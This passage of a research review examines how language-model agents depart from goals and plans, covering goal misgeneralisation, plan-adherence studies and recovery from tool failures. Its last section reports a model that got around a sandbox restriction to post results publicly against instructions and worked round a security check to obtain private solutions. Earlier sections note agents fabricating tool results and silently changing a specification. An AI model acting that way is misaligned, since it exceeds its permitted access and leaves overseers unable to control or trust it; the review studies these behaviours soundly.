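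The evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning might be involved in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They could not rewrite the histories of these runs to test whether self-conditioning caused the failures, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't find an alternative.

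### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In all these cases the agent loses competence. An agent can also remain competent in a new situation but pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

The best-known experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran to the end.

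More practice on the same kind of level would not have helped. *CoinRun* (2023) used this set-up with 100,000 levels and 200 million training steps, but the coin was always in the same place, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout. Varying the coin's position helped. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

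*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues with distinguishing this failure from misgeneralised capability. An agent that falls into lava because a level looks unfamiliar has a capability problem, which better skills would fix. An agent that ignores the coin would only reach the wall sooner if it had better skills. The migration agent could have either problem. If every inventory in its training was complete, the goals "copy the listed tables" and "move all the customer data" always earned the same reward. When it finds the unlisted loyalty-points table, it may therefore leave that table behind, even if it copies every listed table correctly.

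*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a highly capable agent can perform perfectly throughout training and still pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. The proof assumes that two goals make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation, but that the best policies for one goal do very badly on the other in the new situation. It shows that such an agent exists, but not that training is likely to produce it, because it does not address which solutions training methods favour.

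Language models can also keep using a learned behavior where it no longer helps. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an older test in which Gopher, an early DeepMind model, had to work out the value of expressions. The model had learned to ask the user for unknown values, and it kept asking questions even when an expression had no unknowns.

A CoinRun-style test is harder to run on current language-model agents. An experimenter would have to know that two goals coincided throughout the agent's training, then create a situation in which they differ. Outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training to do this. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), fine-tuning on feedback may reward work that merely looks correct, which is one way an agent might come to pursue the wrong objective. One possible safeguard is to reward individual reasoning steps as well as the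 result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for this safeguard comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run.

Ordinary tests of agents don't answer the question either. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the unsuccessful patches (changes to the code) that their larger student model produced before further training. GPT-5 labeled 45% of them as wrong solutions and 41% as failures to follow instructions. A wrong solution could mean that the agent couldn't find the bug, or that it had learned to produce code that resembles a fix.

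### What training for recovery changes

Lauffer and colleagues trained agents to recover by letting the student begin a task, then handing control to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one case, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without success before the expert took over and fixed it. They kept only the successful runs and trained the student only on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 36% of the problems after training on 3,000 ordinary expert runs. It solved 40% after training on a similar number of runs, about a third of which were recoveries.

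When the agent also learned from its own part of the recovery runs, almost all of the benefit disappeared and the result fell to 31.8%. Some training runs succeeded despite long loops in which the agent kept repeating an action or reading files. Lauffer and colleagues had to filter these out, because rewarding only the final result would have reinforced the loops. Recovery training did not eliminate looping, which accounted for about half of the runs that produced no patch under either kind of training.

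Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, chance decides whether the student or a larger teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher also records what it would have done at every turn, and the student trains on those answers. Li and colleagues compared this with other methods for two small models, again on SWE-bench Verified:

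| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student's own runs, scored by the teacher | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The result for reinforcement learning says little about the method in general, since it used only 293 tasks and the others had 2,338 available.

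Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student differed from its teacher in the states the student itself reached. With plain imitation, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style mixture, it stayed near 0.10, which is direct evidence that the method reduces drift, as it was designed to.

The gain came mainly from fewer patches that errors kept from running and fewer changes to the wrong file. The share of all tasks that ended in some other wrong solution rose slightly, from about 42% under plain imitation to 45%, calculated from the published percentages. The training made the student better at carrying out the work, but there is no sign that it corrected misunderstandings of the work's purpose.

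This limit is to be expected, because recovery training adds only the states that an agent's own actions produce. The CoinRun agent can't move the coin by making a mistake, nor can the migration agent remove a table from its inventory that way. To train for such cases, someone has to vary the environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that automates part of this by choosing training levels in which the agent earns much less reward than it could. An agent that runs past coins misses the most reward on levels where the coin isn't at the end, so it trains on more of them. Choosing levels by low reward alone can fail, because some levels offer little reward however well the agent plays. Both approaches can select only from levels that the designers' software can generate, so someone must already have thought of varying the coin's position.

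## How closely do language-model agents follow the plans they state?

An agent's plan and its actions come from the same network, but nothing in its training guarantees that they match. Sinha and colleagues' adding task isolated failures of execution. Most real tasks also require planning, so an agent that fails may have written a bad plan or departed from a good one. Two large studies from 2026 compare plans with trajectories directly. In the first, the agent received its plan in its instructions, and in the second it wrote the plan itself.

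### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code. Its standard instructions include a four-phase plan for fixing a reported bug:

1. Navigate: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
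4. Validate: check the fix with new tests.

The plan is text in the prompt, and the software does not enforce it. A script assigned each action to a phase. It counted writing or running a new test as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the script's.

The score has three parts. Let Φ be the set of planned phases, A the set of phases that appear in the run, and L the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances come in the planned order. Then

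coverage = |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ|

order = L / |Φ|

fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ A|

adherence = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The coverage score falls when the agent skips a phase, the order score falls when it does things in the wrong sequence, and the fidelity score falls when it does something the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another.

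In one of the paper's example runs, the agent tried to reproduce the bug in steps 1 to 4, before it had read the code. It navigated in steps 5 to 7, made its first edit at step 8 and began validating at step 10. The plan put navigation before reproduction, so the four phases, in planned order, first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence contains three of these four numbers, so the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1, and fidelity is also 1 if every action belongs to a planned phase. Adherence is then 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91, although the run did not fix the bug.

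In another run the agent read the code, edited it and submitted the result. Coverage is 2/4. Order is also 2/4, even though the two phases came in the right sequence, because the formula divides by all four planned phases. Adherence is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and an adherence of 0.93. Liu and colleagues consider running those tests good practice, so here the score is lower because the plan omits a useful step. Adding a phase lowers only fidelity, while skipping one lowers both coverage and order.

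### Four models and the same plan

The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, nearly always went through the phases in order but added others, mainly runs of existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added phases but often skipped or reordered them. DeepSeek-R1 adhered to the plan least. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely for hard ones.

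The link between plan adherence and success is hard to interpret. Runs that fixed the bug had significantly higher adherence than runs that failed for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). Adherence was also higher in successful runs for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly lower for GPT-5 mini, but both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.60 and p = 0.285, respectively). GPT-5 mini follows the plan more closely on hard bugs and fails more often on them, so its adherence partly reflects how hard the bug is.

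An agent may also follow a plan closely because it would have taken much the same steps without it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt, most of Devstral-small's runs still went through all four phases in order, and GPT-5 mini's usually went through all but reproduction. Both models fixed only slightly fewer bugs. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched, and the number of bugs they fixed fell much more, even though they had followed the plan less closely when they had it. A plan can apparently help an agent that carries out only part of it.

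A plan that conflicts with an agent's habit can help show which of the two the agent is following. In one of the study's eight settings, the plan put patching a bug before reproducing it. Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first, and its order score fell to between 0.71 and 0.75. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the agent overriding a poor order in favour of one that works better. That may be right, but an agent that couldn't break a habit would behave the same way, and Devstral-small solved somewhat fewer bugs than under the standard plan. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order, and the number of bugs it solved rose from 191 to 196, but this difference disappeared when the researchers kept only bugs with the same outcome in three repeated runs.

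### When the plan itself is poor

Removing one phase from the plan often did more harm than removing the whole plan. Without any plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini usually supplied the missing phases themselves. When the plan omitted only the reproduction phase, they reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and their success rates dropped notably. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it submitted wrong patches that it would otherwise have caught.

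DeepSeek-V3 seems to be an exception, since it lost little when the plan omitted validation, a phase it tended to skip anyway. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about plans. When its plan omitted the reproduction phase, it wrote malformed commands until the software stopped it in 349 runs. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the plan included a harmless extra phase at the end for summarizing the changes.

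The standard plan was not always best either. Without a plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for the bug, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They also consider it possible that the agent had seen the fix during training.

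They tested one remedy for an agent that loses sight of its plan, which was to insert the standard plan into the context again every five steps. Success improved for all four models. Adherence rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so better adherence can't be the whole reason for the improvement. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stopped agents from wandering into side tasks such as exploring unrelated folders. The average adherence with reminders was:

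| | Bug fixed | Bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a large gap in plan adherence between successful and unsuccessful runs. Its unsuccessful runs covered an average of just 28% of the planned phases, which suggests that many ended early. A run that ends early scores low on adherence and also fails, so the gap does not show that departing from the plan caused the failures.

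On SWE-bench Pro, which probably overlaps less with the models' training data, adherence was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular kept reading and editing code without reaching validation. The comparison uses only 31 bugs, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model could fix. Agents may follow plans better on familiar problems, but the Pro bugs are also harder, and the study cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

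### Plans that the agent writes

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each model choose a kind of plan and write its own for the task, instead of giving it a plan in the instructions. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps, and a *sequential* plan is a list that the agent may revise after each step. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals and smaller steps, and a *search* plan sets out several competing routes.

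One study compared three conditions. In the first, a ReAct agent chose one action at a time without a plan. In the second, the same agent received the model's own plan as text. In the third, software ran the task through a program built for the chosen kind of plan. The study tested three models on ALFWorld's household tasks, two web-browsing benchmarks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified.

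For the second condition, a script checked whether the agent had carried out every step of its plan in the stated order. Extra actions in between did not count against it, and the script ignored steps that no action could match. The percentage of runs that passed was:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
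| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

(The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, which leaves out the lowest value as well as all of WebArena.)

Agents preserved longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek preserved 73% of plans with at most three steps, 39% of those with four or five, 31% of those with six or seven and 10% of those with eight to ten. Part of this drop comes from the all-or-nothing test. An agent that kept each step with a constant probability of 80% would preserve 0.8⁴ = 41% of four-step plans, 26% of six-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans, close to DeepSeek's results. These results therefore don't show that DeepSeek became less reliable later in a plan.

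Gemma's results on ALFWorld are harder to explain that way. It preserved 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven. If its chance of keeping to each step were constant, it would have preserved at least 29% of the longer plans. The longer plans may have been of a different kind, since its sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and its hierarchical plans averaged 10. It preserved about half of the sequential plans and fewer than 1% of the hierarchical ones.

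### Making the software enforce the plan

In the third condition, the software controls the order of the steps. The program for predefined plans gives the agent one step at a time and never changes the list. The program for sequential plans calls the planner again when a result requires it, and the program for hierarchical plans passes subgoals to separate workers. The search program runs each candidate plan from a fresh start, and a language model then picks the most promising result.

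Oota and colleagues ran every task through all four programs. For DeepSeek, the percentage of tasks solved was:

| | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| Plan as text | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Enforced, kind chosen by the model | 72.1 | 41.5 |
| Enforced, best kind for all tasks | 91.8 (search) | 44.2 (hierarchical) |

Giving the agent its own plan as text made little difference and slightly lowered success on SWE-bench. Enforcing a plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench, but these gains compare the plan-as-text agent with whichever program turned out best. When the model chose the kind of plan, as it would have to in real use, the gains were 24 points on ALFWorld and 5.5 points on SWE-bench. The models' choices suited individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

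The search program also has an advantage unrelated to following a plan, because it tries each ALFWorld task about 3.3 times on average. To measure the effect of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times and let the same judge choose among the results, which solved 52.6% of the tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeded gave only 60%, so more attempts explain a minor part of the gain. The program's use is limited because it starts afresh on each attempt, and an agent that migrates a live database can't try three plans and keep the best one.

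The program for predefined plans tests more directly whether sticking to a plan helps. Compared with giving the agent the plan as text, it raised success on ALFWorld from 48% to 55.6% for DeepSeek, from 54% to 55% for Qwen, and from 15% to 51.5% for Gemma. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek's success from 47% to 37%. Holding an agent to a fixed list seems to help most when the agent does badly on its own, and it can hurt an agent that would have adapted. Most of the larger gains came from programs that also divide the task, revise the plan or try alternatives.

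Enforcing the order of a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes it. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans for SWE-bench averaged 13.7 steps, and it completed an average of 2.0 of them within the 24-action limit. It finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks, yet it got its best result on that benchmark with these plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 84% of the tasks with hierarchical plans, though it completed only 81% of their steps, compared with 63% of the tasks with sequential plans, which it always completed.

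### The quality of the plan

An agent can faithfully follow a bad plan. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 before seeing how the run went. The grades hardly predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18. For DeepSeek, search plans received the lowest average grade but solved the most tasks.

*DCAS* (2026) reports contrasting evidence. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a separate planning step. Adding a plan raised this by 5.4 percentage points when Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the plan, 6.4 when a much larger Qwen model wrote it, and 15 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it. The same agent carried out the plan each time.

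The two results are compatible if the grades did not measure what makes a plan useful. Most average grades were between 2.4 and 2.9, which leaves little variation to relate to success. The grader also judged the plan without knowing where the objects were or which file contained the bug. A strong model's plan may help mainly because it gets such facts right.

### When a low score is good news

These scores, like any count of departures from the stated steps, rank an agent that replans sensibly below one that sticks to its plan and leaves the loyalty-points table behind. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring adherence rather than maximising it.

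The problem is more serious in the study by Oota and colleagues. They define a sequential plan as one whose later steps may change, but their script compares the run with the steps as first written. In every round of runs, at least 107 of DeepSeek's 134 plans for ALFWorld were sequential, so some of its apparent failures may be revisions that the plan allowed. Search plans raise a similar problem. One plan offered two routes, taking a tomato from the fridge or from the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took a tomato from the countertop. It would have made no sense to carry out every step of both routes.

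People also disagree about whether a run preserved the structure of its plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same answer for 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the script's agreement with each annotator was similar (0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table are therefore better for comparing long plans with short ones than for estimating how often agents depart from their plans.

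Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence on more capable agents is a case study, *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026). In it, two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each carried out a written specification for analysing simulated detector data. Claude Code started work at once, while Codex first asked whether to execute, summarise or review the document. The specification differed from the computing environment in three places. Claude Code corrected all three discrepancies without telling the operator and continued, whereas Codex's run had three interruptions.

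In a second run, Claude Code also raised the limit on the length of generated text from 4,096 to 16,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), which produced a fuller manuscript. All these changes altered the plan's steps but served its goal. Still, an operator who assumed the agent had followed the specification would have been wrong about how it got the result. A few runs of one task can't show how often strong agents depart from a specification in this way, but they suggest that an agent that repairs a plan well won't necessarily report the repair.

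### From reasoning to action

ReAct agents write out their reasoning before each action. This reasoning might reveal a change of plan as it happens, but its usefulness depends on whether the agents then follow it.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested whether models act on their stated decisions in simulated poker. When Claude Haiku 4.5 stated its decision on a separate, labelled line, its action contradicted that decision in only 0.7% of cases. The rate was 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, though DeepSeek-Reasoner included the label in only 62% of its responses. A simpler script that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" reported contradictions in 26% of cases for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. Most of these were errors by the script, which often mistook an option the model had mentioned and rejected for its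 decision. Other studies that extract plans from free text could overcount deviations in the same way.

The larger gap was between the reasoning and the decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning, when 16.7% was enough to justify staying in. It restated its rule to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the required chance by more than five points, but then it only called. Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An agent can therefore state a correct rule and the facts and still not follow the rule, and anyone who checks the decision against the stated reasoning can see the error.

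These agents carried out their latest stated decision about 98–99% of the time, while the agents in the previous study often failed to preserve a plan of five or six steps. The tasks and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the results suggest that agents mostly act on what they wrote last, and stop following a plan when later reasoning replaces it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) supports this reading for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. It sometimes learned that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With written reasoning before each action, the rate was about 2%, whether or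 not the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. But in episodes twice as long, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes could also mislead an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 situations in which a note correctly described a file as unlocked, then locked the file. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 situations with its notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. When it reasoned afresh with the notes in the prompt, it moved the file in 21. A plan written at the start of a task is also an old note, and may mislead an agent in the same way once the facts behind it change.

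When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent followed the substitute even though it conflicted with the agent's own history. An accurate table of all the locks did not help as much as the model's own reasoning. The written reasoning therefore affects what the agent does, rather than only describing a choice the model has already made.

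Even so, an agent can settle on a choice before stating it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. In the median case, its preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning contained an explicit commitment, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the commitment.

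Reasoning transplanted from another decision still redirected the action, so the early preference was not final. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the way. These cases are illustrations, not a measured rate.

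## What do agents do when something unexpected happens during a task?

The agents in the studies of plan adherence departed from their plans without any disturbance from outside. To find out how agents handle surprises, researchers break a tool, change a rule or send new information while a task is under way. The migration agent meets a surprise of this sort when it finds the loyalty-points table, and it can respond in four ways:

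1. It replans within the rules by adding the table to its list and copying it.
2. It stops and asks the operator what to do with the table.
3. It carries on with the outdated plan and copies only the tables in the inventory.
4. It keeps the goal but drops a rule. For example, if the new server has no room for the extra table, it deletes old files there without approval.

Replanning is usually best when the goal clearly covers the new situation, and asking is better when, for example, a table might contain payment data. An agent that carries on may have missed the surprise, or noticed it and done nothing, and these faults need different fixes. An agent that drops a rule may well still complete its task, so the fault is easy to overlook if a test scores only completion.

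### Changes in a simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, where time passes and messages arrive whether or not the agent acts. In one "adaptability" scenario, the user is meeting a friend to view a property and wants the calendar updated if the friend suggests another property or time. The user has already told the agent what to do in that case, so the agent only has to notice the friend's reply and follow the instruction. The "noise" scenarios add random tool errors, changes in how tools must be called, and distractions such as spam. The "ambiguity" scenarios contain impossible, contradictory or unclear requests, and test whether the agent asks for clarification.

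The study covered 14 model configurations, with three runs of each scenario. Four of them solved the following percentages, with ordinary multi-step tasks in the first column:

| | Ordinary | Adaptability | Noise | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
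| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 8.3 |

The columns contain different tasks, so surprises don't explain the whole drop from the first column. The scores also don't show how an agent failed. An agent that never read the friend's message gets the same score as one that read it and entered the wrong time. The ambiguity column is the closest to a measure of how often agents stop to ask, and GPT-5's score there rose from 20.6% with minimal reasoning to 51.9% with the most. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

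### Failures with and without an error message

In *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents could not reliably find a backup plan even when an error message told them to try a different function. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task had a normal version and four versions in which a tool failed. The failing tool returned either an error message or a wrong result that looked valid, and it failed either once or every time.

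An agent counted as having recovered if it successfully retried, switched to another route, or gave up when no route existed. The recovery rate therefore combines replanning with sensible stopping. When the prompt warned the models that tools might fail, their average recovery rates were:

| | Tool fails once | Tool keeps failing |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result, no error message | 28% | 18% |

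(The second row follows from the differences that Zhu and colleagues published.)

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the normal tasks, 49% of those with a single error message and 6% of those with a single wrong result. With the warning, it completed 75.5% of the tasks with an error message and 28% of those with a wrong result. The model evidently could recover from a single error, since a retry is enough, but it often didn't do so without the warning.

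Larger models did not recover much better. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points on normal tasks but only 5 points on recovery. The evidence for this trend is weak, though, because it comes from only six models by different developers.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separately measured whether agents noticed a fault and what they did next. The agents worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Each run had one fault, which was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value of the right type. The six models were the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A language model that was not told about the faults judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

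Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault, partly because the environments produce genuine errors. The 58.8% figure for wrong values therefore probably overstates how often agents spotted them.

The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. A new action after a fault is therefore poor evidence that the agent has understood what went wrong. A different outcome does not show that the fault mattered either, because two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%.

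Kraishan also told agents to check each result, but this did not improve detection. The warning from Zhu and colleagues helped more, perhaps because it outlined recovery strategies too. The difference may also be due to the models, since Kraishan tested his instruction only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

When a tool fails, some agents make up a result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that this sometimes happens even when the error message is in the agent's context. If the migration agent made up matching record counts at step four, it would appear from its report to have followed the plan perfectly.

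Retrying a step that seems to have failed can do harm if the step has already taken effect. For example, if the connection drops after the new server has saved a batch of records but before it has confirmed this, a retry would save the batch a second time. *UndoBench* (2026) therefore places faults at different points before and after a change takes effect. It scores recovery only on tasks that the agent can complete when no fault is introduced, so that a lack of basic skill does not count as a failure to recover.

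### Rules that change without notice

Business rules can change during a task even when every tool still works. According to Daily AI in Testing Briefing's podcast notes, *Mitigating Autonomous Agent Policy Inertia Through Centralized Rule-Drift Verification* (2026), agents then suffer from "policy inertia" and repeat outdated decisions in over a third of test cases. The figure appears to come from *AdaExploreBench* by Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), the first study in the podcast's references, but they measured something different.

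The agents in this study never read the rules and had to work them out. In one scenario, an agent supervises a factory and chooses one of four actions for each work order, such as leaving it where it is or rerouting it. Each order comes with eight numbers, three of which determine the best action. The agent makes 96 decisions in batches of eight and sees the payoffs after each batch. It can also test orders it makes up. About halfway through, without notice, a different number replaces one of the three that mattered, and the effect of another reverses.

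Wang and colleagues ran eight models through 256 such episodes each and scored their decisions on a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect choice gets 100. The six models that had learned something before the change lost an average of 26.9 points right after it. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

The "over a third" figure is based on what the agents reported. Wang and colleagues asked them before the change and again at the end which numbers mattered and in which direction. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of episodes, ranging from 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna. Identical answers don't prove that an agent's decisions stayed the same, and they don't always mean that it kept relying on old knowledge. GPT-6 Luna had named the right three numbers before the change in only 21.1% of episodes, so in at least 44% of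 episodes it repeated an answer that had been wrong or incomplete from the start.

A single episode gives more convincing evidence of inertia. Falling throughput on a production line called for stronger action at first and weaker action after the change. GPT-6 Sol tested two invented orders that differed only in throughput, and their payoffs showed the reversal. It still chose the most drastic action for an order on a line with falling throughput. That action earned −0.33, while another would have earned 0.5. At the end, the model correctly named the new number that mattered but still gave the old direction for throughput. Across all models, agents identified 33.5% of the replacements and 10.8% of the reversals, although the scoring was stricter for reversals.

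When Wang and colleagues forced agents to test more orders, average performance did not improve. Leaving past cases visible helped most models, but Qwen3.8-27B did worse, apparently because it relied on cases from before the change and almost stopped rechecking them.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measured how often agents used commands that no longer worked after some of the available commands changed. Qwen 3.6 27B did so an average of 3.67 times per task, compared with 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of these calls are unavoidable if agents discover the change only when a command fails, so only repeated calls suggest that an agent is slow to adapt. Giving the agents a persistent memory cut the number by about half for Qwen and Gemini, but raised it from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

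Agents may continue with a plan because they haven't fully updated their beliefs about the world. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines 100 cases from ALFWorld's household tasks in which an agent's reasoning ignored a new observation. After the observation, the agent's measured belief moved slightly towards the truth but stayed wrong. The researchers chose these cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. Where information appears also matters. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a study in which agents rarely acted on useful information they came across in the environment. When the researchers put the same information in the task prompt, success rose from 56% to 76%. The loyalty-points table appears in a server listing, where an agent might overlook it.

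An agent can also explain away an unexpected result when it should question its own assumptions. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that had to scrap some circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed the boards were in a fridge because they were damp, searched a "fridge" location that did not exist, and found nothing. It then concluded that someone had already discarded the boards, which were still in the warehouse.

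Agents sometimes make outdated decisions because the information they retrieve is outdated. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports on an agent at a financial firm that kept demanding extra identity checks from customers with high credit scores after the compliance team had dropped that requirement. The new policy was waiting for human sign-off, so the agent kept retrieving the old one, and a more attentive model would have made the same mistake. The firm now sends affected cases to a person until someone approves the new version.

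### Getting round an obstacle

These experiments reveal little about agents that keep the goal and drop a rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives clearer examples from the company's internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

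In one case the model was working on a public benchmark in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around a restriction on outside access and posted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

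The two instructions were not hard to reconcile, since "only to Slack" excludes GitHub. Even if the model was unsure which took priority, the restriction gave it a good reason to stop and ask. Instead, it kept the goal of submitting its result and disregarded two limits on how to do so.

Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission. OpenAI says this was because they were less persistent and failed to find a way around the restriction. So they may have stopped partly because they couldn't get around it. If so, a model that stops at an obstacle can start breaking rules once it becomes more capable, even if its goals don't change.

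In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them. A security check blocked the attempt, and the model worked round it. It told the user what it was doing, and its reasoning matched what it said. By contrast, the coding agent that corrected its specification for gravitational-wave analysis made harmless changes without reporting them. Whether an agent reports a deviation is separate from whether it had permission for it.

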